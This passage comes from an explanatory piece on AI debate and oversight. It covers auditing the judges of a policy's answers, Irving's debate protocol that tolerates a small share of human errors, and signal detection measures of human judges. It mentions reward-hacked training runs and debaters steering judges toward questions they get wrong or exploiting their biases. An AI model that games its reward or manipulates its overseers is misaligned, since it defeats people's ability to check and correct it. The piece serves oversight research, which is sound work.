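Auditing only the cases where judges disagree misses the errors they share, which Kohli found even in unanimous verdicts. Part of the sample should therefore be random, including answers that every judge accepts, and each important topic should have enough cases to detect a negative J. If the developer audits half of the disputed answers but only 5% of the undisputed ones, each audited undisputed answer must count ten times as much as a disputed one when estimating the overall error rate.

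*Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring false positives and false negatives separately, on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training. Since some of the planted biases described earlier took more than 450 steps to appear, audits at regular intervals would be safer. If audits also influence the reward, the developer needs a separate set of audited answers for evaluation.

The trusted answers need checking too, because answer keys can contain mistakes. For many of the questions where debate would be most useful, no trusted answer exists, but reading the policy's output may still help. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent with no access to the judge flagged all six hacked runs in one experiment.

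### Planning for human errors in unknown places

In a 2025 post for UK AISI, Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed changing the debate so that a claim wins only if it holds up even when some human judgments are wrong. He proposed this as an alternative to finding and correcting the errors.

Irving starts from an ideal procedure that checks a claim by asking people very many smaller questions. Debate is a substitute that takes less work because it examines only part of that procedure. Since repeating questions removes only random errors, he assumes that people are systematically wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. This assumption doesn't cover known weaknesses, which developers would have to handle in other ways.

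In the revised debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may reject the human answers to a set of questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate depends on one of these questions, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one human judgment, Bob replaces it and wins. If she has 11 arguments, each sufficient by itself and based on a different judgment, at least one survives. With unlimited ability on both sides, Alice can win only if she has an argument that would hold up whichever answers Bob replaced.

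Bob can't write out his choice for every possible question, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff:

1. The debaters receive the question, and the developers save Cliff before the debate begins.
2. The developers ask Cliff about a random sample of questions to check that it rejects no more than ε of them.
3. Alice and Bob debate, both knowing how Cliff will respond.
4. Whenever they need a human answer, the developers ask Cliff whether to reject it, resetting Cliff each time so that its choices stay consistent.
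5. If Cliff rejects the answer, Bob supplies a replacement.

Cliff would have to anticipate much of the debate, which could be very hard. Irving considers letting Cliff build up its choices as the debate proceeds, but different branches of an argument can depend on the same human answer, so the allowance is difficult to divide. Debaters with limited ability could also protect against only those sets of errors that they can describe efficiently.

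A more basic problem is which questions to count when measuring ε. People may be right on 99% of the questions they normally encounter, while trained debaters steer them towards strange questions, almost all from the other 1%. Developers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume that people rarely get them wrong.

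A commenter asked how anyone could verify ε when the questions have no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to compare ordinary human answers with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. This would reveal some mistakes, but not those that experts share. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would show how much protection is possible while the system remains useful, but not how often people are wrong.

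In another objection, an oracle that can tell whether any computer program eventually stops replaces the human judge. If the debate is about one program, only a tiny share of the oracle's answers about all programs are relevant. Bob could reject all the relevant ones without exceeding ε, and Alice would lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle. The objection assumes that Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

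Where the protocol works, it reduces false positives by making more true claims lose. If too many correct answers have no backup argument, training on the protocol's verdicts could resemble training with the harsh judge described earlier, which accepted so few answers that the policy had little to learn from.

### Measuring how people judge

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, offers a way to examine human errors in more detail. It distinguishes a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones from the judge's general willingness to accept claims. The measure of ability is

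d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A judge who accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a d′ of 2.12. Another who accepts 98% and 47% has almost the same d′ but a J of only 0.51 instead of 0.70. The second judge can tell true from false just as well and may only need a stricter standard. A judge with a low d′ needs better evidence or a more helpful critic.

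An untested proposal would have human judges rate how true each smaller claim in a debate seems, and how confident they are, before choosing a winner. Researchers could then see which kinds of argument mislead judges, and whether judges are less confident when they are wrong. A separate model, trained on the results of psychology experiments, would flag claims likely to exploit human biases. These claims could be withheld from the judges or shown with a warning.

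It is unclear whether such a model could recognize manipulation in a long argument, and a mistaken flag could hide a true claim from the judge. Calculating d′ also requires claims that researchers already know to be true or false. Rare tricks may barely change the overall d′. If 1% of false claims used a trick that always fooled the judge in the example, d′ would fall only from 2.12 to 2.09, so researchers would have to measure d′ separately for different kinds of argument.
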